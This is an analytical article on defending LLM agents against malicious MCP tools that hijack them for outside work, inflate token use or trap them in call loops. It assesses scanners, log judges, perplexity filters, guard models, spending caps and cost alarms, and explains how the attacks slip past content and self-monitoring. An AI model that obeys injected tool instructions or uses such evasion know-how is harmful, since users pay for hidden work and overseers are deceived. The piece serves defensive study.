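MCP-scan is now called Agent Scan and belongs to Snyk. Gearscope's *Snyk Agent Scan* (2026), a hands-on review of version 0.5.4 from May 2026, lists the maker as Snyk, formerly Invariant Labs. Under its new name, it missed most of Shi and colleagues' cases of undeclared resource use. Snyk says it scans for prompt injection, poisoned tool descriptions, mishandled sensitive data and malware hidden in natural language. It now checks skills as well as MCP servers. Augment Code's *Snyk Agent Scan*, an entry in a directory of MCP software, puts the number of risks it detects at more than 15. Its examples include hardcoded secrets and untrusted content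 but not token or compute use.

An older version of *MCP-scan* came closer to what a defender would need here because it had a proxy mode. *MCP-Scan* (2025), a developer's blog post, describes this mode as a way to catch injected instructions during live sessions. A proxy sits between the agent and the server, so it can inspect each response before it reaches the model. Snyk's documentation from May 2026 lists only a one-off scan and a background mode that repeats the scan at intervals.

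MCP Directory lists MCP-watch's check categories, which include leaked credentials, data theft, prompt injection and hidden content. Again, none concerns resource use. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66401* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a critical flaw in MCP-watch versions up to 0.1.2 that let a specially written repository address run commands on the machine running the scanner. Snyk's *mcp-watch@0.1.2 vulnerabilities* lists a later version, 0.1.3.

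### Can token counts reveal outside work?

Zhang and colleagues call a single outside task "statistically indistinguishable from normal system noise". They ran each user task five times with benign tools and recorded the interquartile range of the token counts, which holds the middle half of the values. They then compared the tokens used by one outside task with the distance from the median to the top of that range. One outside task fit within that distance for every category of tool, and eight tasks together fit within it for browser tools.

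This shows less than the quotation suggests. By definition, half of all honest runs fall outside the interquartile range, and a quarter lie above it. Staying inside the range means only that a single affected run doesn't stand out. A defender with many runs can compare averages, which vary much less than single runs, so even a small shift becomes visible with enough runs.

The baseline also rests on only five runs. The upper quartile of five values is usually taken to be the second highest. In nine out of ten sets of five runs, that value would fall somewhere between the 34th and 92nd percentiles of all possible runs. The baseline runs used each model's default temperature, while the rest of the experiment used zero, so the baseline probably contains more random variation than the runs with the malicious tool.

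How many runs would a defender need? Suppose that one group of n runs uses the suspect tool and another group of n uses an honest one. Let Δ be the true difference in the mean token count and σ the standard deviation of single runs. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a detection rate of 80 percent, Δ has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

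n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/Δ)².

The first factor is about 15.7. If Δ is 18.6 percent of the mean and σ is assumed to be 50 percent, σ/Δ is 2.69 and n is about 113 runs per group. Running time is a far worse measure. Honest DeepSeek runs on GAIA research tasks averaged 118.9 seconds with a standard deviation of 121.8 seconds, or 102 percent of the mean. With that much variation, detecting a 3.33 percent shift takes about 15,000 runs per group.

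The 50 percent is an assumption, and two measurements of coding agents suggest that it is too high for repeated runs of one task. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), the cost of such repeats had a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34, so a typical run costs between the central value divided by 1.34 and the central value times 1.34. Redoing the calculation in logarithms, with ln 1.34 in place of σ and ln 1.186 in place of Δ, lowers n to about 46. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive run of a coding problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. That study ran each problem four times. With a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, so the two results agree fairly well.

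Other kinds of task may vary more. *TokenCast* (2026), a study of predicting an agent's token use during a run, repeated 48 tasks from four benchmarks eight or 16 times each with GPT-5.4 and found a wide spread on all four. The 102 percent for running time is also a spread across different tasks, some longer than others. A defender who ran the same tasks with both tools and compared each pair of runs would remove that part of the variation and need far fewer than 15,000 runs.

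A bigger problem is that total tokens don't always rise: they were higher with the malicious tool in 41 of the 49 combinations and lower in eight. With Qwen on GAIA file tasks, they fell by a quarter, from 50,477 to 37,580, even though the agent was doing extra work. Zhang and colleagues explain from the logs that the outside task can change the agent's reasoning, which sometimes leads to a shorter route to the user's answer. These falls lower the average and weaken any test that looks for a rise.

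Seven of the eight falls occurred on GAIA tasks, so the two benchmarks are very different for a defender. Averaged over the combinations, the total rose by about 10 percent on GAIA and 45 percent on GPQA. Both figures can differ from the amount that one outside task adds, since a tool may insert several in one run. The table shows how these shifts affect the sample size.

| What the defender compares | Shift | Spread between runs | Runs per group |
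|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, one outside task | 18.6% | 50% (assumed) | 113 |
| Tokens, one outside task | 18.6% | factor of 1.34 (coding agents) | 46 |
| Total tokens, GPQA tasks | 45% | 50% (assumed) | 20 |
| Total tokens, GAIA tasks | 10% | 50% (assumed) | 390 |
| Running time | 3.33% | 102% (across tasks) | 15,000 |

Running time can even be misleading. With OWL, the hijacked runs used more tokens than the honest ones in all seven categories but finished sooner in six.

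So the claim that the extra work is statistically invisible holds for a single run but not for a few hundred, at least under controlled conditions. Those conditions are hard to get, because the test needs a clean version of the tool for comparison, and a user who installed a malicious tool from the start doesn't have one. The test also assumes that the tool adds work in every run. If the tool added work in only one run in ten, the average shift would be a tenth as large and the test would need a hundred times as many runs, over 11,000 per group instead of 113.

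The test also uses many tokens. On DeepSeek's GAIA research tasks, 113 runs with each version would use about 21.5 million tokens, roughly as many as 2,500 outside tasks would use. A listing site could justify that for a popular tool, but a single user could not. Token counts work much better for detecting large inflation of the kind that Zhou and colleagues measured, where one run is enough.

### Two questions for a log judge

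The content of the log is more distinctive than its length, so Zhang and colleagues gave complete logs to a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, after the runs had finished. In one version of the test, they asked directly whether the log showed a probable backdoor attack through tool calls (a backdoor is a hidden function planted in a program). In the other, they asked indirectly, through the question of whether the agent had strayed from the user's task in a way that consumed unnecessary resources. They told the model to answer only true or false.

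The judge read logs from two of the four models and two of the three frameworks. "Cleared" in the table is the share of harmless logs that the judge passed, so the false positive rate is 100 percent minus this figure.

| Question | Agent's model | Framework | Detected | Cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Qwen | OpenManus | 96.08% | 95.10% | 0.96 |
| Direct | Qwen | OWL | 38.61% | 91.18% | 0.52 |
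| Direct | Gemini | OpenManus | 68.63% | 100.00% | 0.81 |
| Direct | Gemini | OWL | 39.60% | 94.12% | 0.54 |
| Direct | Average | | 60.73% | 95.10% | 0.71 |
| Indirect | Qwen | OpenManus | 100.00% | 6.86% | 0.68 |
| Indirect | Qwen | OWL | 100.00% | 31.37% | 0.74 |
| Indirect | Gemini | OpenManus | 99.10% | 27.45% | 0.73 |
| Indirect | Gemini | OWL | 100.00% | 10.78% | 0.69 |
| Indirect | Average | | 99.78% | 19.12% | 0.71 |

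A positive answer to the direct question is much stronger evidence than a positive answer to the indirect question. It is about 12 times as likely for a malicious log as for a harmless one, compared with 1.2 times for the indirect question. The two questions have the same average F1, but this is misleading because a judge that flagged every log in a half-malicious test set would have an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 50 percent and a detection rate of 100 percent. With the indirect question, the judge comes close to doing that, flagging 81 percent of harmless logs.

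One reason for the gap is that agents normally stray from the task, even when their tools aren't malicious. They repeat searches, open the wrong file and check things nobody asked about. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that expensive runs of a coding problem tended to involve repeated viewing and editing of the same file. A judge that reports unnecessary consumption in such a log may be answering the indirect question correctly, but waste is a poor sign of theft. The direct question requires the judge to identify a highly probable cause, so ordinary waste doesn't qualify. This stricter standard also makes the judge miss attacks that don't look suspicious to it.

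Perhaps a third question would work better than either. The judge could look for a task that the user didn't set, identify the response in which it first appeared, and say where the solution went. This would distinguish a hijacked agent from one that had only wandered off task, even if nothing in the text looked hostile. Nobody has published a test of such a question on these logs.

For the direct question, detection depended more on the framework than on the model. The detection rate was 96 and 69 percent for OpenManus but 39 and 40 percent for OWL, in which several agents work together and leave a more complicated record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this complexity hides the attack. Having more outside work in the log doesn't seem to help detection much. In the DeepSeek runs, an outside task used over 20,000 tokens on average with OWL, far more than with the other frameworks.

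Zhang and colleagues conclude that LeechHijack is resilient against existing defences. That is fair for the two scanners and for token counts from a single run, but not for a judge given the direct question. That judge reached an F1 of 0.96 on OpenManus with Qwen and found about two in five malicious logs even on OWL. However, 0.96 is the best of four results, and the people who wrote the question also built the attack. They told the judge to look for a backdoor in tool calls, and a company that reviewed its logs for general signs of trouble might not do as well. The percentages are also consistent with groups of about 102 logs, so the 96.08 percent could easily be anywhere from 90 to 98 percent in a larger sample.

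Weak verdicts become more useful when a defender combines them, because a malicious tool usually takes part in many runs. In the worst result, Qwen with OWL, the judge flagged 39 percent of malicious logs and 9 percent of harmless ones. If a site collected 20 logs for each tool and rejected the tool when the judge flagged at least five, it would catch 93 percent of malicious tools and wrongly reject about 3 percent of honest ones. This method needs far fewer runs than a comparison of token counts, and it doesn't require an honest version of the tool. But these rates assume that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge tends to misread the logs of one particular tool, 20 logs of that tool add much less evidence than they would if the errors were independent. The user also can't recover the tokens used in those 20 runs, but can stop using the tool.

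### Newer models and other judges

All four models that Zhang and colleagues attacked are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and providers have since released several generations of stronger models. A newer model might recognise that the attacker's task isn't part of the user's request and ignore it. It might also solve the task faster and more accurately, which would leave a smaller trace and give the attacker better results. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models.

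The closest evidence is *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents will use valuable resources for someone with no right to them. Its benchmark has 900 prompts built from 300 scenarios, and the resources include GPUs, API quotas, private documents and official accounts. The improper requests succeeded in 89.6 percent of cases with GPT-5.5, 84.1 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 82.8 percent with Qwen3.8-Max and 70.0 percent with Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the same attacker asked for the resource itself, such as the API key, the agents handed it over in only 3.4 to 7.6 percent of cases.

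The request arrives in the prompt rather than in a tool's response, so this is not a replication. An agent has more reason to obey a prompt than a line of text from a calculator, so the rates for outside work could be lower. Gemini's lower rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because only 4.8 percent of its failed cases involved a refusal or another safety response. In 83.3 percent, the agent never used the resource.

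Zeng and colleagues also tried several defences with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent's model. AgentDoG, a safety monitor for agents, lowered the attack's success rate only from 84.1 to 83.0 percent. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta's LlamaFirewall package, asks a language model whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. It lowered the attack's success rate to 55.1 percent, but the agent's success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 90.4 to 65.4 percent, so much of the improvement may come from blocking work in general.

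Their own defence, ResGate, did better, cutting the attack success rate to 23.6 percent while 89.3 percent of legitimate tasks still succeeded. It checks a request before the agent starts, identifies the resources the request would use, and compares them with a fixed list of the requester's permissions. It would probably do nothing against a tool like LeechHijack, because the user who starts the run is entitled to the resources and asks an honest question, and the outside task enters only after the check.

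Operating system records have a similar gap. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on shared computing clusters, points out that a hijacked agent can start an unrelated job under the user's own account, and the system will record only permitted activity. To see the problem, a reviewer needs to know the agent's task as well as its actions. The main reason to read a complete trajectory is that it contains both.

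*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested AlignmentCheck as a judge of completed logs. The judge checks each action in turn against the user's request and the earlier actions, and flags the whole log if any action appears to serve a goal the user didn't set. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, it detected 90.0 percent of hijacked logs and flagged 17.3 percent of harmless ones with Llama 3.3 70B as its model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 88.3 and 3.8 percent.

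A newer model seems to have made the judge more precise there, but not on AgentDrift, a second benchmark made of artificial logs. On AgentDrift, Llama detected 84.7 percent of attacks with a false positive rate of 22.1 percent, while Claude detected 87.4 percent with a false positive rate of 31.3 percent. Some of the harmless logs are deliberately hard to tell from attacks, and Llama may have had an advantage because a Llama model generated the logs. Still, the false positive rate rose from 4 to 31 percent with the same model and question, so users should measure it on their own logs.

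Unlike outside work, most of these attacks lead the agent to do something visible and harmful, such as sending data or money to the wrong person. AlignmentCheck reads only tool names and call arguments. If the agent solves an exam question in text that never becomes part of a call, AlignmentCheck has no record of the work until the agent sends the answer as an argument. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' test read the entire log, including the response that introduced the question. Nobody has published results for AlignmentCheck on logs of outside work, so it is unknown which approach works better for them. The agents in the AgentDojo runs were also old, and GPT-4o alone produced 81 percent of the hijacked logs.

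A detector trained on example logs is cheaper than a large judge but may miss attacks unlike those it was trained on. Abbasi and colleagues trained five such detectors on AgentDrift and applied them to AgentDojo, where none ranked hijacked logs above harmless ones more reliably than chance. When trained and tested within AgentDojo, one of the five, a simple classifier that compares word frequencies, ranked a hijacked log above a harmless one 99.6 percent of the time, largely because the attacks there reuse a few fixed phrases. A detector trained on LeechHijack logs could get a similar score for the same reason, then miss a tool that words its tasks differently.

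## Content monitors, spending caps and inflated tool calls

The content monitors that Zhou and colleagues tested in *Beyond Max Tokens* missed almost all inflated tool calls, because they check for suspicious wording and the only obvious oddity in these runs is their length. Inflated calls can multiply an agent's token count by several hundred, so they ought to be much easier to catch than an outside task, which adds perhaps a fifth. Normal variation can hide an increase that small in a single run.

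### The experiment

The malicious tool in this attack returns the correct result only after the agent has made repeated, very long calls to it. The agent treats the extra calls as part of the tool's normal procedure. The attacker doesn't change the user's question, the model or the program that runs it, and the attack begins only after the agent has chosen the tool for a legitimate reason.

The six models were Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B, GLM-4.5-Air, Mistral Large, Llama-DeepSeek-70B and Seed-32B. The tasks were 261 queries on 105 servers from ToolBench and 203 queries on 80 servers from BFCL, two collections of tool-use problems. Each query needed only one tool. Each model output was limited to 16,384 tokens, but a run could contain several outputs.

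Zhou and colleagues ran all their experiments in an emulator, where the tools returned fixed placeholder values instead of live data. This setup isolates the effect of the server's text, but it probably also makes benign runs shorter and more regular than they would be in practice, since real tools return errors, long documents and incomplete answers.

Output tokens rose 66- to 658-fold, and energy use rose about 100- to 560-fold. For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, energy use went from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours. The long runs also used much more of the graphics processors' key-value cache, the memory that holds intermediate results for text the model is still processing. Peak use was typically below 1 percent with benign tools and between 35 and 74 percent under attack.

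Other users of the same hardware would notice the attack too. Zhou and colleagues ran a fixed harmless workload alongside the agents, and its speed fell by 35 to 66 percent, about half on average. They ran 25 agent queries at a time, apparently all with malicious tools, so one affected user among many would slow the others less.

The user would notice little wrong except a long wait. With benign tools, the agents completed 84 to 100 percent of tasks. With malicious tools, they both made the long repeated calls and completed the task in 76 to 96 percent of queries.

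### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each token on the basis of the tokens before it. If a text has N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 13 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. Security researchers use perplexity to find attack text produced by automated search, which often looks like gibberish and gets a very high score. A perplexity filter flags text that scores above some limit.

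Zhou and colleagues set the limit at the highest score of any honest tool description in the two collections. For each run, they scored the user's query and the tool's first response and kept the higher score. The table also includes Overthink, an older attack that inserts an unrelated reasoning problem into the text the model reads.

| Scoring model | Limit | Inflating tool | Overthink |
|---|---|---|---|
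| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.31 | 13.34 | 17.23 |
| Ministral-8B | 38.57 | 11.35 | 14.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.70 | 15.10 | 18.79 |

The inflating tool scored between 16 and 29 percent of the limit, so the filter did not flag it. Its messages are fluent, conventional instructions, which a language model can easily predict.

The available data don't establish whether a filter could instead flag text for being too predictable. The inflating tool scored lower than Overthink on all three models, but Zhou and colleagues give only the maximum score for honest descriptions, so it's impossible to tell how many honest tools also score below 13. Many probably do, because dates, tables and standard error messages are also predictable. The data are also unsuitable because only the higher of two scores is kept, so a very predictable tool response's score is lost when the question is less predictable. Neither score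 covers the agent's own calls, which contain nearly all the extra tokens.

### Self-monitoring and safety judges

Zhou and colleagues tested self-monitoring by prompting the agent's model to check whether its own behaviour was suspicious enough to abort the run. The detection rate stayed below 3 percent for every model. The same prompt often caught Overthink, because an unrelated puzzle stands out in a run about the weather, whereas a long tool call looks like a necessary step towards the answer.

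Two safety judges, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, read the complete trajectory and also flagged fewer than 3 percent of the attacked runs. Their developers trained them to recognise unsafe content, such as instructions for violence or crime. A currency conversion that takes 80,000 tokens contains nothing of the kind. Its harm is the cost, which does not appear in any category of forbidden text. (Both judges flagged most Overthink runs, presumably because the inserted material resembles an attempt to manipulate the model.)

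Zhou and colleagues report no false positive rate for these monitors, but a monitor that misses 97 percent of attacks is of little use even if it never raises a false alarm.

Despite these results, language models might still work as judges of inflated calls. When a judge reviewed LeechHijack logs, its detection and false alarm rates depended heavily on the question it was asked. For inflated calls, the judge could be asked whether the length and number of the calls fit the tool's purpose. A weather lookup needs a place name and a date, so a call of several thousand tokens is suspicious even if every word in it is harmless. Zhou and colleagues did not test a question like this.

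### Token caps and call limits

A cap on the tokens in a session works even if nobody recognises the attack. If an honest run uses c tokens and the cap is L, the user loses at most L − c tokens per query, and the amplification factor can't exceed L/c. L is hard to choose because honest usage varies widely. Seed-32B wrote 1,298 output tokens per ToolBench query with honest tools, while Mistral Large needed only 87 tokens per BFCL query. A cap of 12,980 tokens, ten times Seed-32B's usage, would let a malicious tool increase Mistral Large's usage about 150 times.

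A cap also can't distinguish tokens used on a hard problem from tokens used on needless calls, because it measures only the session total. A run that ends just below the cap raises no alarm. Zhou and colleagues found that the attack still succeeded with most models under tight caps and call limits, and used up much of the available budget. They describe these controls as throttles.

Another problem with limiting the number of calls is that the attack doesn't need many. Zhou and colleagues' attack had a budget of six tool calls per query, and they gave a version of Overthink the same budget. Many legitimate tasks need more than six. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a limit of five consecutive tool steps on 60 legitimate workflows of eight to 12 steps, and the limit stopped all 60 at the sixth step.

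That study concerns a related attack, in which a malicious tool returns long responses that the host keeps in the context, so the user pays for them again at every later step. It also tested spending caps. On 24 honest workflows with Mistral Small 4, a fixed cap of $0.10 interrupted nine, and only 13 succeeded. A second policy also started at $0.10 but raised the cap, first to $0.13 and then to $0.16, when the host verified that the agent was making progress. It interrupted none, and 22 succeeded.

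The second policy also had a larger maximum budget, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking progress. A fixed cap of $0.16 might have done as well on honest tasks. Prompt caching also affected the result. The fixed cap allowed nine of 12 successes when its run came second and could reuse cached text, but only four of 12 when it came first. Checking progress should matter more with a malicious tool. Such a tool could spend all of a fixed $0.16, but under the second policy it would have to let the agent reach real milestones to get the extra $0.06.

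Few published tools seem to include such limits. Zhang, Xia and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related software and found signs of a token, rate, call or spending limit in 71, or 1.9 percent. This count is a poor measure of how well users are protected, because a malicious server would leave such limits out and the ones that matter therefore belong in the host.

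### An alarm based on normal cost

Zhou and colleagues recommend defences that compare a run with normal behaviour, but they did not build one. The simplest version would record how many tokens each tool normally uses and raise an alarm when a run uses, say, 20 times as many. Their published averages allow a rough check of this approach. Figures in the table are output tokens per query.

| Collection and model | Honest mean | Alarm at 20 times | Attacked mean | Amplification |
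|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 5,200 | 81,830 | 315 |
| ToolBench, Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 12,760 | 65,273 | 102 |
| ToolBench, GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 12,680 | 63,694 | 100 |
| ToolBench, Mistral Large | 127 | 2,540 | 61,354 | 483 |
| ToolBench, Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 3,940 | 65,546 | 333 |
| ToolBench, Seed-32B | 1,298 | 25,960 | 85,037 | 65.5 |
| BFCL, Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 3,900 | 77,052 | 395 |
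| BFCL, Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 15,400 | 67,585 | 88 |
| BFCL, GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 7,780 | 67,656 | 174 |
| BFCL, Mistral Large | 87 | 1,740 | 57,255 | 658 |
| BFCL, Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 3,140 | 68,464 | 436 |
| BFCL, Seed-32B | 950 | 19,000 | 90,298 | 95 |

The attacked mean is more than three times the alarm level in all 12 pairs. The closest case is Seed-32B on ToolBench.

A high mean doesn't guarantee that every attacked run sets off the alarm, since a few enormous runs could pull up the average. The limit on output length restricts how far this can go. Suppose that a run consists of at most six tool calls and a final answer. It then has at most 7 × 16,384 = 114,688 output tokens. If the attacked mean is m and the alarm level is T, the share of runs above T must be at least

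(m − T)/(114,688 − T).

For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, that gives 70 percent. The lowest value in the 12 pairs is 49 percent, for Mistral Large on BFCL. These are worst cases, and the real shares are probably much higher. Even at 49 percent, the chance of at least one alarm in five runs would be about 97 percent if the runs were independent. (Some runs may have included extra calls after errors, which would lower these minimum shares somewhat.)

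The alarm could also stop the run. If the host counted tokens as the model wrote them, Llama-3.3-70B would stop at 5,200 tokens instead of about 82,000, or 94 percent fewer. If the host counted tokens only after each output was complete, the first long call could add as many as 16,384 tokens before the alarm could stop the run.

In a run with only one tool, it is obvious which tool to suspect. In other runs, the host could add up the tokens the agent writes in its calls to each tool. This should work well against Zhou and colleagues' attack, because the agent writes most of the extra tokens in these calls. It would work less well if several tools shared the extra calls.

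The false positive rate is unknown because the paper doesn't report the spread of honest costs, but Markov's inequality caps it at 5 percent. Costs are never negative, so if more than one honest run in 20 cost at least 20 times the honest mean, those runs alone would push the mean above its actual value. A company with 1,000 runs a day could still get up to 50 false alarms a day.

Knowing the standard deviation would give a much better bound. If the mean is μ, the standard deviation is σ and the alarm goes off at k times the mean, the false positive rate is at most

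σ²/(σ² + (k − 1)²μ²),

a result called Cantelli's inequality. With k = 20 and a standard deviation equal to the mean, the bound is 0.28 percent, or about three false alarms a day in the same company.

Both bounds assume the defender knows the true mean for the tasks in question. They don't apply if the baseline comes from ten easy queries and the user then asks a hard one. As with outside work, the baseline must also come from an honest version of the tool or, failing that, from similar tools.

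Zhou and colleagues' data can't show whether a separate baseline for each tool is worth the trouble, because the averages are for whole collections, not single tools, and all the honest tasks are short. A single limit of 25,960 tokens for every model and tool would also be below all 12 means under attack. Separate baselines should be more useful when honest tools differ widely in how many tokens the agent has to write. For example, an agent may have to write thousands of tokens to save a report to a file but only a few to look up an exchange rate.

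### Smaller inflation

An attack can raise costs substantially without triggering an alarm set at 20 times the normal cost. In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured another attack that inflates costs through a malicious tool, using 95 realistic tasks and a pool of 527 tools. They counted input and output tokens, weighting output five times as heavily. The attack raised the average cost to 32.4 times normal on GLM-4.6, the model they had tuned it for. Without further tuning, it raised the average to 3.4 times normal on DeepSeek-V3.1, 3.1 on Qwen3-Max, 2.2 on Kimi-K2 and 2.0 on GPT-5.

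These averages include runs in which the agent never called the malicious tool. If usage in those runs was normal, the average for the remaining runs was between about 2.3 and 6.1 times normal on the four models, still well below the alarm threshold. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that a similar attack in OpenClaw, a working agent program, raised token use six- to sevenfold.

Lowering the alarm level would catch more of these attacks but allow more false alarms. The table gives the highest possible false alarm rate at several levels, with the standard deviation unknown and with two assumed values for it.

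| Alarm level | Spread unknown | σ equal to the mean | σ half the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times the mean | 5% | 0.28% | 0.07% |
| 10 times | 10% | 1.2% | 0.31% |
| 5 times | 20% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 3 times | 33% | 20% | 5.9% |
| 2 times | 50% | 50% | 20% |

The actual rates are probably lower, because these bounds cover the worst possible distribution. An alarm at five times the mean looks practical for tools with fairly steady resource use, and the average OpenClaw run would trigger it. An alarm at twice the mean probably isn't practical for single runs, since repeated runs of the same coding problem can differ by a factor of two even without a malicious tool.

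Comparing averages makes more sense for detecting a doubling of cost. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the sample-size formula used earlier for outside work gives about 16 runs with the suspect tool and 16 with one that doesn't inflate costs. That is feasible for a site that lists tools, and far fewer than the hundred or more runs needed to detect a 20% increase.

Some malicious runs may not cost noticeably more than honest ones. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared three kinds of malicious tool response with honest responses in four-step runs. The malicious runs cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the honest ones. No cost alarm could reliably separate these groups, but the user loses very little in each run. The large losses in their study came from runs with many more steps.

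### Later tests of alarms and budgets

Nobody seems to have tested an alarm set at a multiple of each tool's normal resource use, but two later studies come close. *Persistent Billable State* includes an alarm that goes off when the context grows by more than 10,000 tokens between consecutive model calls, or by more than 2,000 tokens if that gain is more than three times the size of the first prompt.

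The growth alarm went off twice in 1,050 honest runs, a false positive rate of 0.19 percent. Both runs had very short first prompts, and the researchers removed both false alarms with a small change to the rule, which they made after seeing the results. A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens also produced no false alarms and stopped the same six recorded attacks, but it acted later. On average, 26.1 percent of an attack's cost had accrued when the ceiling stopped it, compared with 5.1 percent for the adjusted growth alarm.

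The false positive rate may be higher in practice. The 1,050 runs are the same 210 scenarios repeated five times, with four models (one of them from two providers), and average only about three steps. An honest tool that returned a long legal document could easily add 10,000 tokens at once. The growth alarm did let all 60 longer workflows finish, but the researchers designed those tasks themselves.

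A plain spending alarm was less sensitive. Without any defence, 51 of the 69 malicious runs with a known price cost more than $0.10, so an alarm at that amount would have caught 74 percent of them. The most expensive of the nine honest runs with a known price cost $0.025, but nine runs are too few for a useful estimate of the false positive rate.

The growth alarm would probably also catch Zhou and colleagues' attack, provided the host keeps the agent's calls in the context. Llama-3.3-70B's 81,830 tokens, spread over six calls, come to about 13,600 per call, above the 10,000 limit. The smallest mean under attack comes to about 9,500 per call, which would set off the alarm only if the first prompt had fewer than about 3,200 tokens. A first prompt that short is likely in these simple tasks.

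A tool is harder to catch if its designer knows about the alarm. Zhang, Xia and colleagues built seven attack sequences with knowledge of every limit. The growth alarm stopped only one of them. Fixed limits on tokens, calls and spending stopped the other six, and no sequence cost more than $0.105. Defenders therefore need fixed limits as well as the alarm, even though these limits can interrupt long, legitimate tasks.

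*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets budgets from honest runs instead of choosing a fixed number. Its system divides a task into subtasks and gives each a single token budget, which the agent can't renew by retrying. To set it, the system ranks n honest training tasks by how far the subtask that used the most tokens in each exceeded a baseline fitted on other tasks. It then takes the task at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the share of tasks that may exceed the estimate. With 99 tasks and an α of 5 percent, that is the 95th. The budget is the baseline plus that task's excess, with an optional safety margin. If the first request alone needs more, the system starts from that amount instead.

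Chen and colleagues calculated separate budgets for each model and subject area and tested them on customer-service and similar tasks. An agent using Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76 percent of honest tasks with and without the system, and token use rose by 0.2 percent. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, success rose from 83 to 86 percent and token use fell by 1.4 percent. They give no separate false alarm rate, but frequent false alarms would probably have lowered success or raised token use.

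They then tested three kinds of attack at several strengths. The table gives the results for Qwen at the highest attack strength, in thousands of tokens per task. Tasks without an attack used about 180,000 tokens each with either version of the agent.

| Attack | Without budgets | With budgets | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool response | 912.8 | 210.9 | 76.9% |
| Several large responses kept in the context | 274.7 | 212.8 | 22.5% |
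| Repeated errors that cause retries | 218.3 | 207.2 | 5.1% |

The reductions differ widely, mainly because the attacks added different amounts to the normal cost. With budgets, the cost under all three attacks was 15 to 18 percent above normal. The repeated errors had added only about a fifth without budgets, so the system could save little. None of the three matches Zhou and colleagues' attack, in which the agent itself writes most of the extra text.

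Stopping a run at its budget protects the user's money but can leave them without an answer. Chen and colleagues therefore set aside a fixed reserve that the agent can use to resume an interrupted subtask. Averaged over all attack strengths, the agent completed 55 to 64 percent of tasks with this reserve and 21 to 31 percent without it. Even with the reserve, the success rate under the strongest attack with several large responses was 43 percent, compared with 57 percent for an agent with no budgets.

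The system also needs tasks divided into subtasks in advance, and a trusted record, such as an order database, that shows when each subtask is complete. A company's refund service can meet those conditions, but a general assistant usually can't. Because the budgets are set per subtask, not per tool, an operator whose agent runs out of tokens still has to check the log to find out which tool was responsible.

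## Repeated calls across several tools

Counting tokens or calls for each tool works best when one tool causes all the waste. If several tools send the agent back and forth between them, each may account for only a modest share of the total. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) built 14 such tools on three servers and added them to the legitimate tools of two agents. In the worst case, a model's average token use rose 142-fold.

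### The experiment

Three of the tools require repeated confirmations. Five form a staged review of the agent's answer, in which later stages can send the agent back to earlier ones. The other six send the agent to side questions, such as alternative methods or historical background, and the last one restarts the series. All the tools use trivial code, and Lee and colleagues modelled them on the checking and revision steps in many legitimate tools.

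The first agent was a general-purpose ReAct agent, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls. For each question it had 100 benign tools, drawn at random from a large collection, with or without the 14 malicious ones. The second was Qwen-Code, a coding assistant in real use, with 44 benign tools. When included, the malicious tools made up 12 percent of the first agent's tools and 24 percent of the second's, which is more than most users would install by accident. All the models were open-weight, because provoking loops on a commercial service could break its terms of use.

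The ReAct agent worked on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), science questions (GPQA) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). Token use rose in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, by factors from 1.04 to 14.6. On GPQA, five of the six models stayed within eight percentage points of their normal accuracy, so a user who checked only the answers could easily miss the attack. On HumanEval, the accuracy of three models fell from 30–41 percent to 3–9 percent, which a user would notice.

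The accuracy figures are less certain than the token figures. Accuracy on AIME fell by over 30 points for three models but rose from 40 to 60 percent for GLM-4.7. Lee and colleagues describe their results as averages of five runs, yet every accuracy matches a whole number of correct answers. Averages of five runs would rarely do that, so the accuracies may come from single runs.

Qwen-Code worked on seven programming problems that every model could solve with the assistant's standard tools.

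| Model | Tokens, honest tools | Tokens, malicious tools added | Token factor | Time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 | 2.6 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 | 10.4 |

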